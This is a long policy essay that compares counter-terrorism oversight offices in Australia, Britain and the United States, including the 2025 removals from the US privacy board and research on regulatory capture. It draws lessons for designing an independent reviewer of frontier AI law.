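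Another offence, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, could apply to journalists. A person committed it merely by dealing with information that reached a foreign government or similar body, if they were reckless about harm to national security. Blight noted that anything posted on the internet reaches foreign governments. He wanted the law to exclude genuine journalism from the offence instead of leaving it as a defence. He also recommended repealing some offences of preparing for foreign interference, creating a new offence for foreign governments that pressure people into leaving Australia, and raising penalties for serious crimes committed on a foreign government's behalf. The Law Council of Australia supported most of his 20 recommendations.

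Under the espionage laws, an official's decision to mark a document as secret can determine whether someone has committed a serious crime, yet officials keep no record of their reasons. Blight objected to the same feature in an earlier review of secrecy offences. He says the government accepted his recommendation on it, and a bill on secrecy offences was before Parliament in 2026.

His last major report recommended a narrower definition of terrorism, with a clearer distinction between terrorism and protest and more caution about labelling attacks on property. The government presented it to Parliament in November. *Defining terrorism, but what about the politics?*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute think tank, found the case persuasive and the concern about an overly broad definition unusual, but criticised the report for treating the meaning of "political" as generally well understood.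 The report followed two days of public hearings, and his office published a transcript and written answers from the Attorney-General's Department, the Department of Home Affairs and federal prosecutors. Outsiders can therefore check some of the evidence, which they could seldom do with Anderson's private briefings.

No one appears to have published a count of how many of the monitors' recommendations the government has carried out. The Attorney-General's Department's *Reports of the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM)* collects the government's responses but does not add them up. According to it, a report without a response either contained no recommendation that needed one, or made recommendations that "have been considered or superseded through later legislation". This wording does not show whether the government adopted a recommendation, rejected it or passed a law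 that made it irrelevant.

### Renwick and Hall on powers and custom

Renwick and Hall debated the two models in London in November 2022 and again in Sydney the following March. By Hall's account, Renwick emphasised the monitor's statutory powers and the government's duty to publish reports quickly. Hall preferred the British model, "at least in this jurisdiction". He argued that the government gives him sensitive information because Parliament, the press and the public would react strongly if it stopped. He thought that because written powers must have limits, governments would be tempted to impose a careful remit, and officials might refuse to share anything the law did not require. He also pointed to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has statutory powers but has complained of poor cooperation.

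The British record supports part of this, since reviewers have generally seen what they asked to see. But custom has not made the office as secure as Hall suggests. Blackbourn notes that in July 2014, on the day the Australian government decided to keep its monitor, the British government announced that it would replace its reviewer with a board, a plan it later dropped. Hall also attributes much of his access to the stature of his predecessors. An AI reviewer would have no predecessors, and a developer in another country would have less reason than a minister to worry about angering Parliament.

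His worry about narrow remits applies only partly to Australia. Parliament has had to keep adding laws to the list in the Act, such as those on stripping people of citizenship and temporarily excluding them from the country. But the monitor's remit is still broader than that of the British reviewer, who has no general right to review counter-terrorism law. Hall, who comments on bills himself, also believed that the monitor's statutory role did not include this. Whatever the Act allows, INSLM lists submissions by Blight on at least three bills, two of them connected with his own reviews, as well as one to a parliamentary inquiry into AI.

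There is no clear sign that Australian officials disclose only what the law forces them to. But it is hard to know how much the monitor's coercive powers help, because officials may cooperate without a summons if they know one is possible.

Hall found the publication deadline harder to answer. He wrote that British reviewers had all felt some frustration at the three to four months ministers usually took to publish an annual report. The only consolation, he said, was that the delay gave officials longer to get used to the recommendations, so they might be more willing to accept them by publication.

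Later delays were longer and had little visible benefit. The government apparently held Hall's report on 2024 for more than five months. On the day of publication, Mahmood (2026) told Parliament only that she would consider the recommendations and "respond formally in due course". The government took about five months after publication to reply to his report on 2023. It can respond faster, since it appears to have published its response to Hall's *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025) at the same time as the report. Officials may also have changed their minds privately during the longer delays, but there is no public evidence of it.

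The government can take time to consider a report without keeping it secret, so a statute could set one deadline for publishing the report and a later one for the government's reply. Blight waited about seven months for a reply on the covert cyber powers and still called the government prompt.

### Two countries and three monitors

Comparing the two offices cannot show how much statutory powers matter, because there are only two countries and they differ in many other ways. British courts can test terrorism powers against the European Convention on Human Rights, and such cases helped to change the port powers that Anderson had criticised. Australia has no national bill of rights, so judges there are less likely to take up a monitor's argument that ministers have ignored. Australian governments often lack a majority in the Senate, which may make an independent report more useful to their opponents.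 The British office is also more than thirty years older.

Comparing Australia's own monitors avoids some of these problems. Walker, Gyles and Blight all had the power to summon witnesses and demand documents. Walker wrote detailed annual reports while working part-time, Gyles's annual reports barely evaluated the law, and Blight, who had more money and a full-time post, completed several long reviews. Their powers can't explain these differences, which probably came from time, staff, ministers' demands and each monitor's own abilities. The 2010 Act left most of these to the government.

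## The US privacy board and the choice between a board and one person

For nearly nine of the past nineteen years, the US privacy board has had too few members to act, even though a five-member board ought to be harder to empty than a one-person office. President Trump's removals in January 2025 left it with only one member.

### Five seats and a quorum

Congress created the board in 2004 on the advice of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The board was originally part of the White House. According to the official history, *The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, Congress rebuilt it in 2007 to exercise independent oversight, though it remained part of the executive branch.

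The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the board needs a quorum of three to act. It reviews the executive branch's actions against terrorism and advises on whether privacy and civil liberties are adequately considered.

The board's members and staff can read classified documents and question officials at any federal agency, and can complain to the head of an agency that resists. But the board has to ask the Attorney General to subpoena documents from a private company. By 2024 the board had mentioned no problems with access in its reports, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, a proposal to copy the board for AI. It was mainly short of people. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one listed as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million.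 Only the chair worked full-time, and most members had left after about three years. Since its creation the board had published eight reports on counter-terrorism programmes and four follow-ups.

### Two reports on the NSA

In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most telephone calls in the United States. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation.

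In January 2014 the board decided, three to two, that the law did not allow this. The majority, David Medine, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald, pointed out that nearly all the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them. The law also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records, and did not let officials order a company to hand over each day's new records indefinitely.

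The majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. The agencies had an interest in supplying their best examples, so if even those showed little benefit, the programme probably provided little.

The board's first recommendation was to end the programme, according to ClearanceJobs' *Intelligence Community Embraces Watchdog PCLOB* (2016). The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, since judges had repeatedly accepted it, and would have kept the programme with tighter limits. But they supported most of the other recommendations, including one for outside lawyers who could argue against the government in the secret surveillance court.

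Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015 and provided for such lawyers. The board shares the credit with several others. Six days before the board's report, President Obama had announced that he would end the programme in its existing form, although the board had already briefed him on its conclusions. A separate panel he appointed had recommended a similar change, and a federal appeals court held the programme unlawful a month before Congress acted.

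The board was less critical of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect Americans' communications with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collected data for information about those Americans. In July 2014 all five members agreed that the core of the programme was lawful and valuable, but warned that parts of it, including these searches, came close to being unconstitutional. To address this, Medine and Wald wanted a court to approve searches for Americans, while Brand and Cook preferred internal controls. In 2016 the board reported that the agencies had at least partly carried out every recommendation in both reports, or had taken significant steps towards doing so.

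The board split over searches again in September 2023. Three Democratic members recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for them, and two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, dissented. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years with new limits on the FBI but no warrant requirement. An amendment to add one had failed on a tied vote in the House.

The board split by party in its votes on telephone records in 2014 and on searches in 2023, but Congress acted on the majority's main proposal only in the first case. The evidence against the telephone programme was much stronger, and the president had already turned against it. As in Britain, the overseer's advice had the most effect when other powerful people wanted something similar.

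### Four periods without a quorum

| Period | Length | Members in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | About four and a half years | None | The Senate confirmed four members |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | About 21 months | Two, then one | The Senate confirmed three |
| Mid-2021 to February 2022 | About seven months | Two | The Senate confirmed two |
| From January 2025 | More than 22 months by December 2026 | One | Apparently not yet over |

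The first three periods came about without any hostile act, because terms ended, members resigned, and presidents and senators were slow to replace them. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that the board, which was losing members that year, had about eight staff and had been preparing for months to work without a quorum. The party-balance rule makes the board's findings more credible to both parties, but it also makes the board harder to keep running. It made the delay worse because a president has to work with the other party to fill at least two seats. A lack of cooperation had also held up appointments under Presidents Bush and Obama.

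### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official told the three Democratic members to resign within two days or lose their posts. They did not resign, and Trump removed them. The Cross-Border Data Forum, a group that studies international access to data, notes that the orders contained no allegation of wrongdoing. One seat was already vacant, so Williams was the only member left.

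Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued in February. They alleged that the removals' only purpose was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

The board's statute does not say whether a president can dismiss a member early. Originally, it said members served at the president's "pleasure". Congress later deleted that phrase and gave members fixed terms, which LeBlanc and Felten took as a sign that it wanted to protect members from dismissal (MLex, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control*, 2025). The government answered that the statute contained no clear protection and that Congress was unlikely to have created one in 2007 (MLex,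 *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025).

Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the two members in May 2025. He thought that an unlimited power of dismissal would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were meant to oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). On 1 July three judges of the D.C. Circuit suspended his order (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). They found that the government was likely to win because Congress must state any limit on removal clearly. Courts have sometimes read such a limit into a statute, but only for officials who decide cases, and this board only analyses and advises. The loss of the board's quorum did not persuade the judges either, because the Supreme Court had let similar removals stand pending appeal despite the same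 argument.

The board's lack of power thus made its members easier to dismiss. This is a reason to doubt that governments will leave an AI reviewer alone just because it cannot give orders.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

The appeal was then on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that Congress could not prevent a president from dismissing the FTC's commissioners without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling rests on the FTC's executive power. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

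The privacy board does none of these things, so its members can argue that the ruling does not cover them. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and on the same day it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. But it also overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect members of some expert boards that lacked substantial executive power. The privacy board would have fitted that exception closely. If the appeals court keeps to its view that Congress never protected the members, it will not need to decide whether the Constitution would have allowed Congress to do so.

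On 13 November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court to side with the members. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that an appeals panel considered removals from two government boards four days later. The privacy board was probably one of them. No decision appears to have followed by early December, so the July 2025 order is still the latest ruling on whether its members are protected from removal.

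Even a court victory might not restore the board's quorum. Felten could have stayed only until January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but his return would give the board two members, one fewer than it needs, unless the Senate confirmed someone else.

Congress could explicitly protect an AI reviewer from removal by statute, which would answer the appeals court's main objection, but nobody yet knows whether that protection would survive *Slaughter*. Congress could instead put the reviewer in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, but the intelligence agencies might then be less willing to share secrets.

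The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules as one option for Congress after *Slaughter*, because the Senate could then keep a commission from acting by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. That gives the Senate some leverage over a president who wants to use a regulator's powers, but very little over one who wants no criticism from a watchdog and would be happy to see it unable to act.

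### What one member could still do

Without a quorum, the board cannot adopt reports or recommendations or give formal advice, but its staff can still work. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted a policy for future periods without one. Williams explained in a February 2025 speech that staff could continue substantial analysis and publish it as long as one member remained.

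The policy's most prominent product so far is the PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report published on 2 April, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire. Staff concluded that the programme was still very valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). They also worried that the FBI had become too hesitant to search for Americans' information and might miss threats as a result. These searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

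*A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, called the board's report a strong case for renewal. Civil liberties groups rejected the report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", a pun on the board's initials, PCLOB. The board replied that it was following the policy it had adopted while it still had a quorum.

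The staff may be right about the FBI. A fall of about 90% in one year could mean that agents had stopped making improper searches, but they may have stopped making some useful ones too. But Williams dissented in 2023 when the majority wanted a court to approve these searches, and in 2026 she had no colleague who could dissent from her. Readers of the 2023 report could compare two accounts from people who had seen the same classified evidence, while readers of the 2026 report had only one, when many already doubted the board's independence.

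By late November Congress was again considering whether to renew Section 702. A surveillance court ruling on the programme was still secret 72 days after its release was due (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). A board with members from both parties could have read such a ruling on the public's behalf.

### Why Europe relied on the board

The removals also affected companies that send personal data from the EU to the United States. EU law lets them do so freely only if the European Commission has found that the data will have adequate protection there. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, largely because of American surveillance. When the Commission approved a third, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in 2023, it relied on the privacy board as one of the checks on the intelligence agencies. In a 2022 order,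 the president had asked the board to examine the agencies' new safeguards and to review each year how the government handled Europeans' complaints.

The framework has so far survived the removals. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. But the court assessed American protections as they stood when the Commission approved the framework in 2023, so events in 2025 could not change the result. His appeal is pending (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

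After *Slaughter*, European attention moved to the FTC, which enforces the companies' promises under the framework. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, asked the Commission to review the framework. The campaign group noyb argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling had major implications for transfers. In November a Commission official, Louisa Klingvall, replied that the ruling chiefly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. That is a reasonable reply about the FTC, but the privacy board oversees government access, and the framework has largely lost that overseer.

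More than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework, so officials have strong reasons to keep it going. Williams also still speaks for the board abroad, and in April 2026 she addressed a privacy conference in Venice on international cooperation over data, according to the PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. The veil effect can therefore outlast the oversight if other institutions rely on an office and stand to lose by admitting that it has stopped working properly.

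### Britain's abandoned board

In July 2014, the British government announced that it would replace the UK terrorism reviewer with an Independent Privacy and Civil Liberties Board. The US board inspired the plan, and the new body would have had a somewhat wider remit than the reviewer, according to Just Security's *UK Government Proposes Creation of its own Privacy and Civil Liberties (Oversight)*. Anderson warned that every member would need the same unrestricted access to secrets that he had as reviewer.

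Parliament enacted something much weaker in the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, which kept the reviewer and allowed the Home Secretary to set up a board to advise and assist them. Ministers never set up the board.

The UK government rejected a panel in 1984 for reasons of security, not cost. Clive Walker, Anderson's adviser, revived the idea in 2011. In *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, Anderson accepted that Walker's panel could bring more diverse approaches and perhaps more authority. He thought the case for a panel was strongest for a complete review of terrorism law, but noted that an influential review of that kind in 1996 had carried one man's name.

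For the regular job, Anderson preferred a single reviewer. He argued that dividing the work would narrow each member's view of it, and that a panel would struggle to maintain the close personal relationships the job depends on. He also warned that good candidates might not want to sit on a committee, and that its reports might expose disagreements or, worse, become "the bland products of compromise".

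The American record supports some of this. By 2024 only one member had ever completed a six-year term, although the part-time posts and the cap on members' working days may explain this better than a dislike of committees. Critics have also said that the board's report on Executive Order 12333, which governs much American spying abroad, was weak. But in the board's report on the telephone records programme, the majority said plainly that the programme was illegal.

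Anderson's worry about open disagreement is less convincing. Readers of the board's work on telephone records could see that members of both parties supported many of the reforms but disagreed about the law. A single reviewer has to decide how much of the opposing case to include, and nobody else with the same access can object if the reviewer includes too little. The danger with a board is that members will vote with their party so often that readers can predict the result without reading the report. The division over FBI searches in 2023 came close to this.

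The American board has done worse on continuity than either one-person office. Britain's post was empty for about seven months before Hall, and Australia's for nearly two of its first seven years. A board could avoid much of this disruption if two members could publish jointly or if members could stay until their successors arrived. Members of the American board may stay for only one extra year.

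A panel has a clearer advantage for frontier AI than it did for terrorism law. As a lawyer, Anderson could master most of his subject, but an AI reviewer would need to understand both legal powers and technical tests. One person with good advisers could manage this but would have to trust their judgement, whereas an engineer on a panel could publish a dissent.

### The 2024 proposal for an AI board

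*An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published in Just Security, proposed that Congress either expand the privacy board or create a similar body to oversee the AI that national security agencies use. The Biden administration had introduced safeguards for federal AI but exempted national security systems. The oversight body would follow a system from the first decision to use it through its operation, and recommend stopping it if the need did not outweigh the risks to people's rights. It would have full-time members, a committee of technical experts, competitive salaries, and access to training data, test results and the models themselves. It would also have to seek declassification of its reports, because a member of the privacy board had criticised the board for not doing so with its report on XKeyscore, an NSA surveillance tool.

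These were sensible answers to the board's problems as they appeared in 2024, but the proposal treated the board's independence as a proven strength. Within a year, Trump had removed most of the board's members. The proposal would have kept six-year terms and added no explicit limit on removal and no rule for what happens without a quorum. If Congress had adopted it unchanged, a president could probably have removed the AI authority's members in the same way.

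Full-time posts might even have made the members easier to pressure. LeBlanc and Felten told the court they were not owed back pay, because their other work paid them more than the board did. They could afford to refuse to resign and go to court. Someone whose whole income came from the authority might be more careful not to offend the president. Anderson gave much the same reason for keeping his own post part-time.

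The proposal also kept the requirement to go through the Attorney General, whom the president can dismiss, to subpoena private companies. That might be tolerable when most of the evidence is in government files, but developers hold much of the evidence that a reviewer of frontier AI law would need. An administration on good terms with a developer could block the reviewer by declining to issue a subpoena.

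The proposal would only partly fit frontier AI law, since its remit covers the AI that agencies use. The privacy board's counter-terrorism remit would probably exclude most of the NSA's classified testing of companies' models under Executive Order 14409. The wider remit proposed in 2024 might exclude it too, because the NSA is testing the models and not necessarily using them.

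## Interview research and disputes about capture

Anderson and Hall wrote many of the accounts of how the British office works, and both had reason to think well of it. A few academics have studied it from outside, partly by interviewing reviewers. These academics describe several ways a government can influence a reviewer without interfering in any report.

### What reviewers told researchers

The largest study is Blackbourn, de Londras and Morgan's *Accountability and Review in the Counter-Terrorist State* (2019). It covers everyone who reviews British counter-terrorism, including the UK terrorism reviewer, courts, parliamentary committees, regulators and campaign groups. The three legal scholars interviewed 24 people, among them former home secretaries, former reviewers, civil servants, lawyers and campaigners, according to the chapter *The Prevailing Approach to Review*.

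The University of Birmingham's *Counter-terrorism Review Research Interviews* (2018) reports that its researchers invited nearly 100 people, hoping for 12 to 15 interviews. They started from a common list of questions and let each interviewee expand on whatever seemed important. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from their transcripts and documents instead of starting with one. They also considered surveying the public or running focus groups, but didn't have the time or staff.

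The interviewees were therefore mostly people who take part in reviews and probably would not if they thought reviews were pointless. The 20 questions in Blackbourn and colleagues' *Appendix* (2019) cover access to information, frustrations, and what determines whether a review leads to change. None is directly about whether anyone had pressed a reviewer to soften a report, although an interviewee could have raised it.

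The study's main criticism is that the government controls too much of the process. Ministers largely decide whether a review takes place, who conducts it, what it covers, when the public sees it and what happens afterwards. In 1984, for example, the British government offered an annual review to head off an amendment that would have written a commission of inquiry into the Prevention of Terrorism Act, according to the University of Birmingham's account of the British office. In 2014, ministers also proposed a board that would have had to "provide public assurance" that officials paid enough attention to privacy and civil liberties. Blackbourn, in *Accountability, Counter-Terrorism and Civil Liberties*, objected that this could make the board serve the government.

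Blackbourn adds an example of commissioned work displacing a reviewer's own plans. In January 2016 Anderson told the Home Secretary that he would review executive powers, including TPIMs, that year, but the government then commissioned the bulk powers review. The TPIM review did not happen, so nobody examined how ministers were using their new power to relocate suspects.

Blackbourn and colleagues found that the government also favours some reviewers over others. Those with access to secret material seem to understand the problem better, so ministers listen to them more. A favoured reviewer can pass on what community groups and campaigners say, but whether they do depends largely on the individual. The government seems to have given less attention to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published several reports on terrorism law between 2010 and 2015. Blackbourn could find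 no government response to them.

The finding most relevant to capture is about "pitch", the researchers' term for how a reviewer frames criticism. According to the University of Birmingham's *Notes from the Field* (2019), reviewers knew that the government might dismiss a very forthright report as unhelpful, but that a tactful one might not challenge the government at all. Blackbourn and colleagues add that the government tends to ignore reviews that call for wholesale change or question the basic assumptions of counter-terrorism. This gives reviewers who want results a reason to recommend more modest changes.

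This can be sensible, because a modest safeguard that ministers adopt may protect more people than a new statute they refuse to consider. But a reviewer who thinks the law is basically sound would write much the same report as one who thinks it isn't and has decided there is no point in saying so, and readers can't tell the two apart.

Despite all this, Blackbourn and colleagues judged counter-terrorism review "quite effective as an accountability mechanism". That verdict covers the whole system, including courts that can give orders, not just the reviewer. They thought reviews concentrated on whether measures were lawful and effective, with too little attention to how they affected society. They also thought Parliament made poor use of the system. Blackbourn notes that when the TPIM law came up for renewal in 2016, a Commons committee debated it for 32 minutes and the Lords for 17.

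Research on the reviewer's office comes from a small group of scholars. In *Independent reviewers as alternative* (2014), Blackbourn compared the mandates, independence and influence of the British and Australian offices, as possible alternatives to review by judges. She treated independence and influence separately, which is useful because a reviewer can have either without the other. In her 2017 comparison, she concluded that Anderson had left the British office stronger than he found it. Blackbourn and Walker, in *Independent assessment of the current balance between terrorism laws and civil liberties*, found that the British reviewer adds something to the other checks on government, though Clive Walker had worked for the office as an adviser to Anderson.

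Interviews are a good way to learn how influence works and what insiders worry about, but they are a poor measure of how common capture is, because someone who had gradually come to share officials' views would probably tell an interviewer, sincerely, that nothing had changed.

### Three routes to capture by government

A reviewer might become too close to the government because ministers picked a sympathiser, because the reviewer needs officials' goodwill to see the files, or because years among officials changed the reviewer's views. Testing each explanation requires different evidence.

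Ministers can select a reviewer who suits them, since the Home Secretary appoints the reviewer and decides whether to extend the term, as Solicitors Journal's *Jonathan Hall's KC oversight role extended* reported of Hall's last extension. It is harder to show that they have used this power to get a compliant reviewer. The most likely example is Lord Carlile, who wrote in his first report that he took the need for special terrorism laws as "a basic tenet, not open to question". Critics attacked this approach as too narrow. Long exposure to officials can hardly explain it, because this was his first report. Ministers may have chosen someone who agreed with them, or he may have been following his terms of reference, which dated from 1984 and asked how officials were using the powers, not whether the powers should exist.

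Anderson's appointment is evidence against deliberate selection. In his first report on the Terrorism Acts, he already asked whether they were necessary and proportionate, so he was a poor choice if ministers wanted another reviewer like Carlile. A better test would be whether reviewers become more critical once ministers have nothing left to offer them. Hall planned to return to the Bar full time in November 2026, according to *Jonathan Hall KC*, a profile by his chambers, 6KBW College Hill, so by his last year he had little reason to please the Home Office. Some of his sharpest public disagreements with the government date from that year, but they concerned a recent decision to ban a protest group, so he could not have voiced them much earlier.

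If the government used access to files to influence reviewers, there should be cases in which officials withheld files after a critical report. No such case involving a British statutory reviewer seems to be publicly known. Anderson got more files after complaining in public, and the government gave him the bulk powers review a year after he had called its surveillance law incomprehensible. This is reasonable evidence against open retaliation, but it doesn't rule out reviewers softening their criticism to keep their access, since officials would then have no reason to withhold anything.

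One way to look for self-restraint is to compare what reviewers say in private, or after leaving office, with what they published at the time. Anderson's private letter on the draft Counter-Extremism Bill seems to have been blunter than the 15 questions he published. The difference might reflect tact, or respect for the draft's confidentiality. If former reviewers regularly disclosed serious criticisms they had kept out of their reports, the case that access leads to capture would be much stronger.

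Drift in outlook is the hardest to detect, because detecting it requires evidence that the reviewer's views changed and that contact with officials caused the change. Anderson suspected such drift in his own views on port powers. Hall has also described a change. *UK terror watchdog* (Lownie, 2026) reports that, after more than seven years as reviewer, he told a festival audience in London in October that he was "these days, less tolerant of free speech" than many of them.

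But the world had also changed. In January, after the murder of Jews at Bondi Beach in Australia, Hall gave a lecture that his office published as *The Lessons of Bondi Beach* (2026). It argued that the precautionary principle, under which the state acts before direct harm occurs, justified renewed attention to some anti-Israel chants. Someone could reach that view by absorbing the habits of security officials, or by reading about attacks in the newspapers. A reviewer who became more critical of a power the longer they watched officials use it would be evidence against drift. Hall's repeated questions about phone searches at ports are a modest example.

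### The disputes about Jonathan Hall

In Hall's last year, critics questioned his independence, mainly because of what he had said about protests over Gaza. On 19 November, the columnist Owen Jones (2026) objected in *The UK's Terror Watchdog Wanted to Ban Palestine Demos* that Hall had called for a ban on pro-Palestinian demonstrations, defended the government's ban on the protest group Palestine Action, and accused human rights organisations of tolerating violence. Jones thought this record raised serious questions about Hall's impartiality, and that Hall himself had escaped scrutiny.

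Hall's call about demonstrations came in April, after two Jewish people were stabbed in Golders Green, north London. Middle East Eye's *UK terror watchdog urges 'moratorium' on pro-Palestine marches* (2026) reported that he wanted a pause because of recent antisemitic attacks. A moratorium is temporary, so "ban" is a little strong, but nobody could have marched while it lasted. In July he said that major charities had abandoned civil liberties in favour of activism, according to *Leading charities 'scrambled' by Gaza warns anti-terror tsar Jonathan Hall* (Prinsley, 2026). Reviewers rely on such organisations for evidence that officials won't supply, and groups that distrust a reviewer may refuse to take part. This remark may have damaged his work more than his views on the marches did.

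The dispute also reached Parliament, where on 7 September Jeremy Corbyn, the former Labour leader, asked the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office to list the countries to which it had facilitated visits by the reviewer since 2019. Uma Kumaran replied for the department a week later that the reviewer "regularly engages with other countries but does so independently of the Government". She named no countries, and her answer implies that the department had not arranged any visits. A reviewer could avoid such questions by publishing a list of official trips, showing who paid for each one and whom the reviewer met.

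Hall does not appear to have replied publicly to Jones's article. The closest thing to an answer is his statement in Counsel several years earlier that the reviewer is "beholden to no one" and must remain an independent outsider however much access the government allows. His successor, Rupert Jones, took over four days after the article appeared.

Hall also contradicted the government on one of the subjects where critics thought him too sympathetic to it. According to *Government Terrorism Adviser Casts Doubt on Palestine Action Iran Link* (Brown and Childs, 2026), he was due to say in a Channel 4 documentary in February that government press briefings linking Palestine Action to Iran were "wrong". This was particularly damaging to ministers because he had defended the ban on the group, so nobody could easily dismiss him as a supporter of it. In his annual report, published in the same week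 as his call for a moratorium, he warned against stretching terrorism law to cover activists. He wrote that the ban had exposed "real uncertainty" about whether serious damage to property alone should count as terrorism, according to Al Jazeera's *UK's 'terrorism' laws risk overreach, watchdog warns* (2026).

Most of the criticism of Hall is about his opinions on a bitterly contested subject. It does not show that ministers influenced him, and his call for a moratorium put pressure on them as well as on the marchers. A reviewer can be independent of the government and still lose the trust of people who disagree with him about a war. For frontier AI law, the equivalent might be a reviewer who had campaigned for or against a pause in AI development. That reviewer's reports might be fair, but many people on the other side might not believe them.

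Brown and Childs report that Hall was a member of the government's proscription review group, which took part in consultation on the Palestine Action ban. This less noticed detail raises a better question about independence from government, which is how freely a reviewer can criticise decisions he helped officials consider. Anderson was careful about this in 2014, when he declined to tell a parliamentary committee whether the measures in a new bill were lawful. Blackbourn warns that if a reviewer approves a measure in advance and it turns out badly, ministers may quote the approval back. Hall, by contrast, published notes on bills and proposed the state threats power that Parliament enacted in 2026, so a new reviewer may be better placed to judge how that power works.

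Reviewers have opposed the government many times. Anderson, for example, refused to accept the case for bulk hacking, and Hall called for the government to stop imposing TPIMs until suspects were sure of legal funding. But an example or two should make little difference to anyone's opinion about capture, because even a captured reviewer would criticise something occasionally. Suppose a reviewer examines ten separate laws, each with an even chance of working. Under the invented approval rates from the theoretical case, a captured reviewer would criticise at least one of them 74% of the time, and an independent reviewer would almost always do so. The number of laws criticised would be more informative, since the independent reviewer would criticise four or five of the ten on average and the captured one only one or two.

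The disputes are an even worse guide to how common capture is. People question a reviewer's independence when they dislike the conclusions and care about the subject, so a reviewer who grew too trusting about the Treasury's asset-freezing procedures would probably never attract a hostile article. The public arguments of 2026 show who had lost confidence in Hall and why, but neither they nor the interviews can be used to estimate how often reviewers are captured.

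### Capture by industry

Capture by industry is easier to study with statistics, because some regulators make thousands of similar decisions and many of their staff later join the firms affected. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms they might have hoped to join. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later work cited them.

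Other research suggests the opposite. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the results fitted the idea that lawyers who hope for private jobs enforce the law aggressively to show their skill, but the study also found signs of leniency in some groups of lawyers.

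One possible reason for the difference is that a courtroom lawyer's future employers can see how good the lawyer's work is, while few people notice a generous decision on a patent. A reviewer's work would be only partly visible. The report is public, and a searching one might impress a future employer, but nobody outside would know which files the reviewer chose not to open or which of a developer's explanations the reviewer accepted too easily. An office that produced one report a year would also make too few decisions for anyone to repeat either study on it.

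AI poses a further difficulty because few people can judge a frontier model without having worked for a company that builds one. The removal of Collin Burns as director of CAISI in 2026 illustrates the problem. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and White House officials had raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that he moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job, and was removed after four days.

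There was a real conflict of interest to manage, because CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. Selling shares removes a financial interest but not friendships or a way of thinking. If Kwak is right about cultural capture, the friendships may matter more than the financial interest. A cautious government could reasonably have decided not to appoint someone so recently employed by a developer.

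But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Officials knew where Burns had worked when they appointed him. His removal may therefore have been less about protecting CAISI from industry than about keeping out someone connected to a company the White House disliked. The public facts do not show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true. Either way, another expert with a similar background would have reason to hesitate before giving up shares and moving house for such a job.

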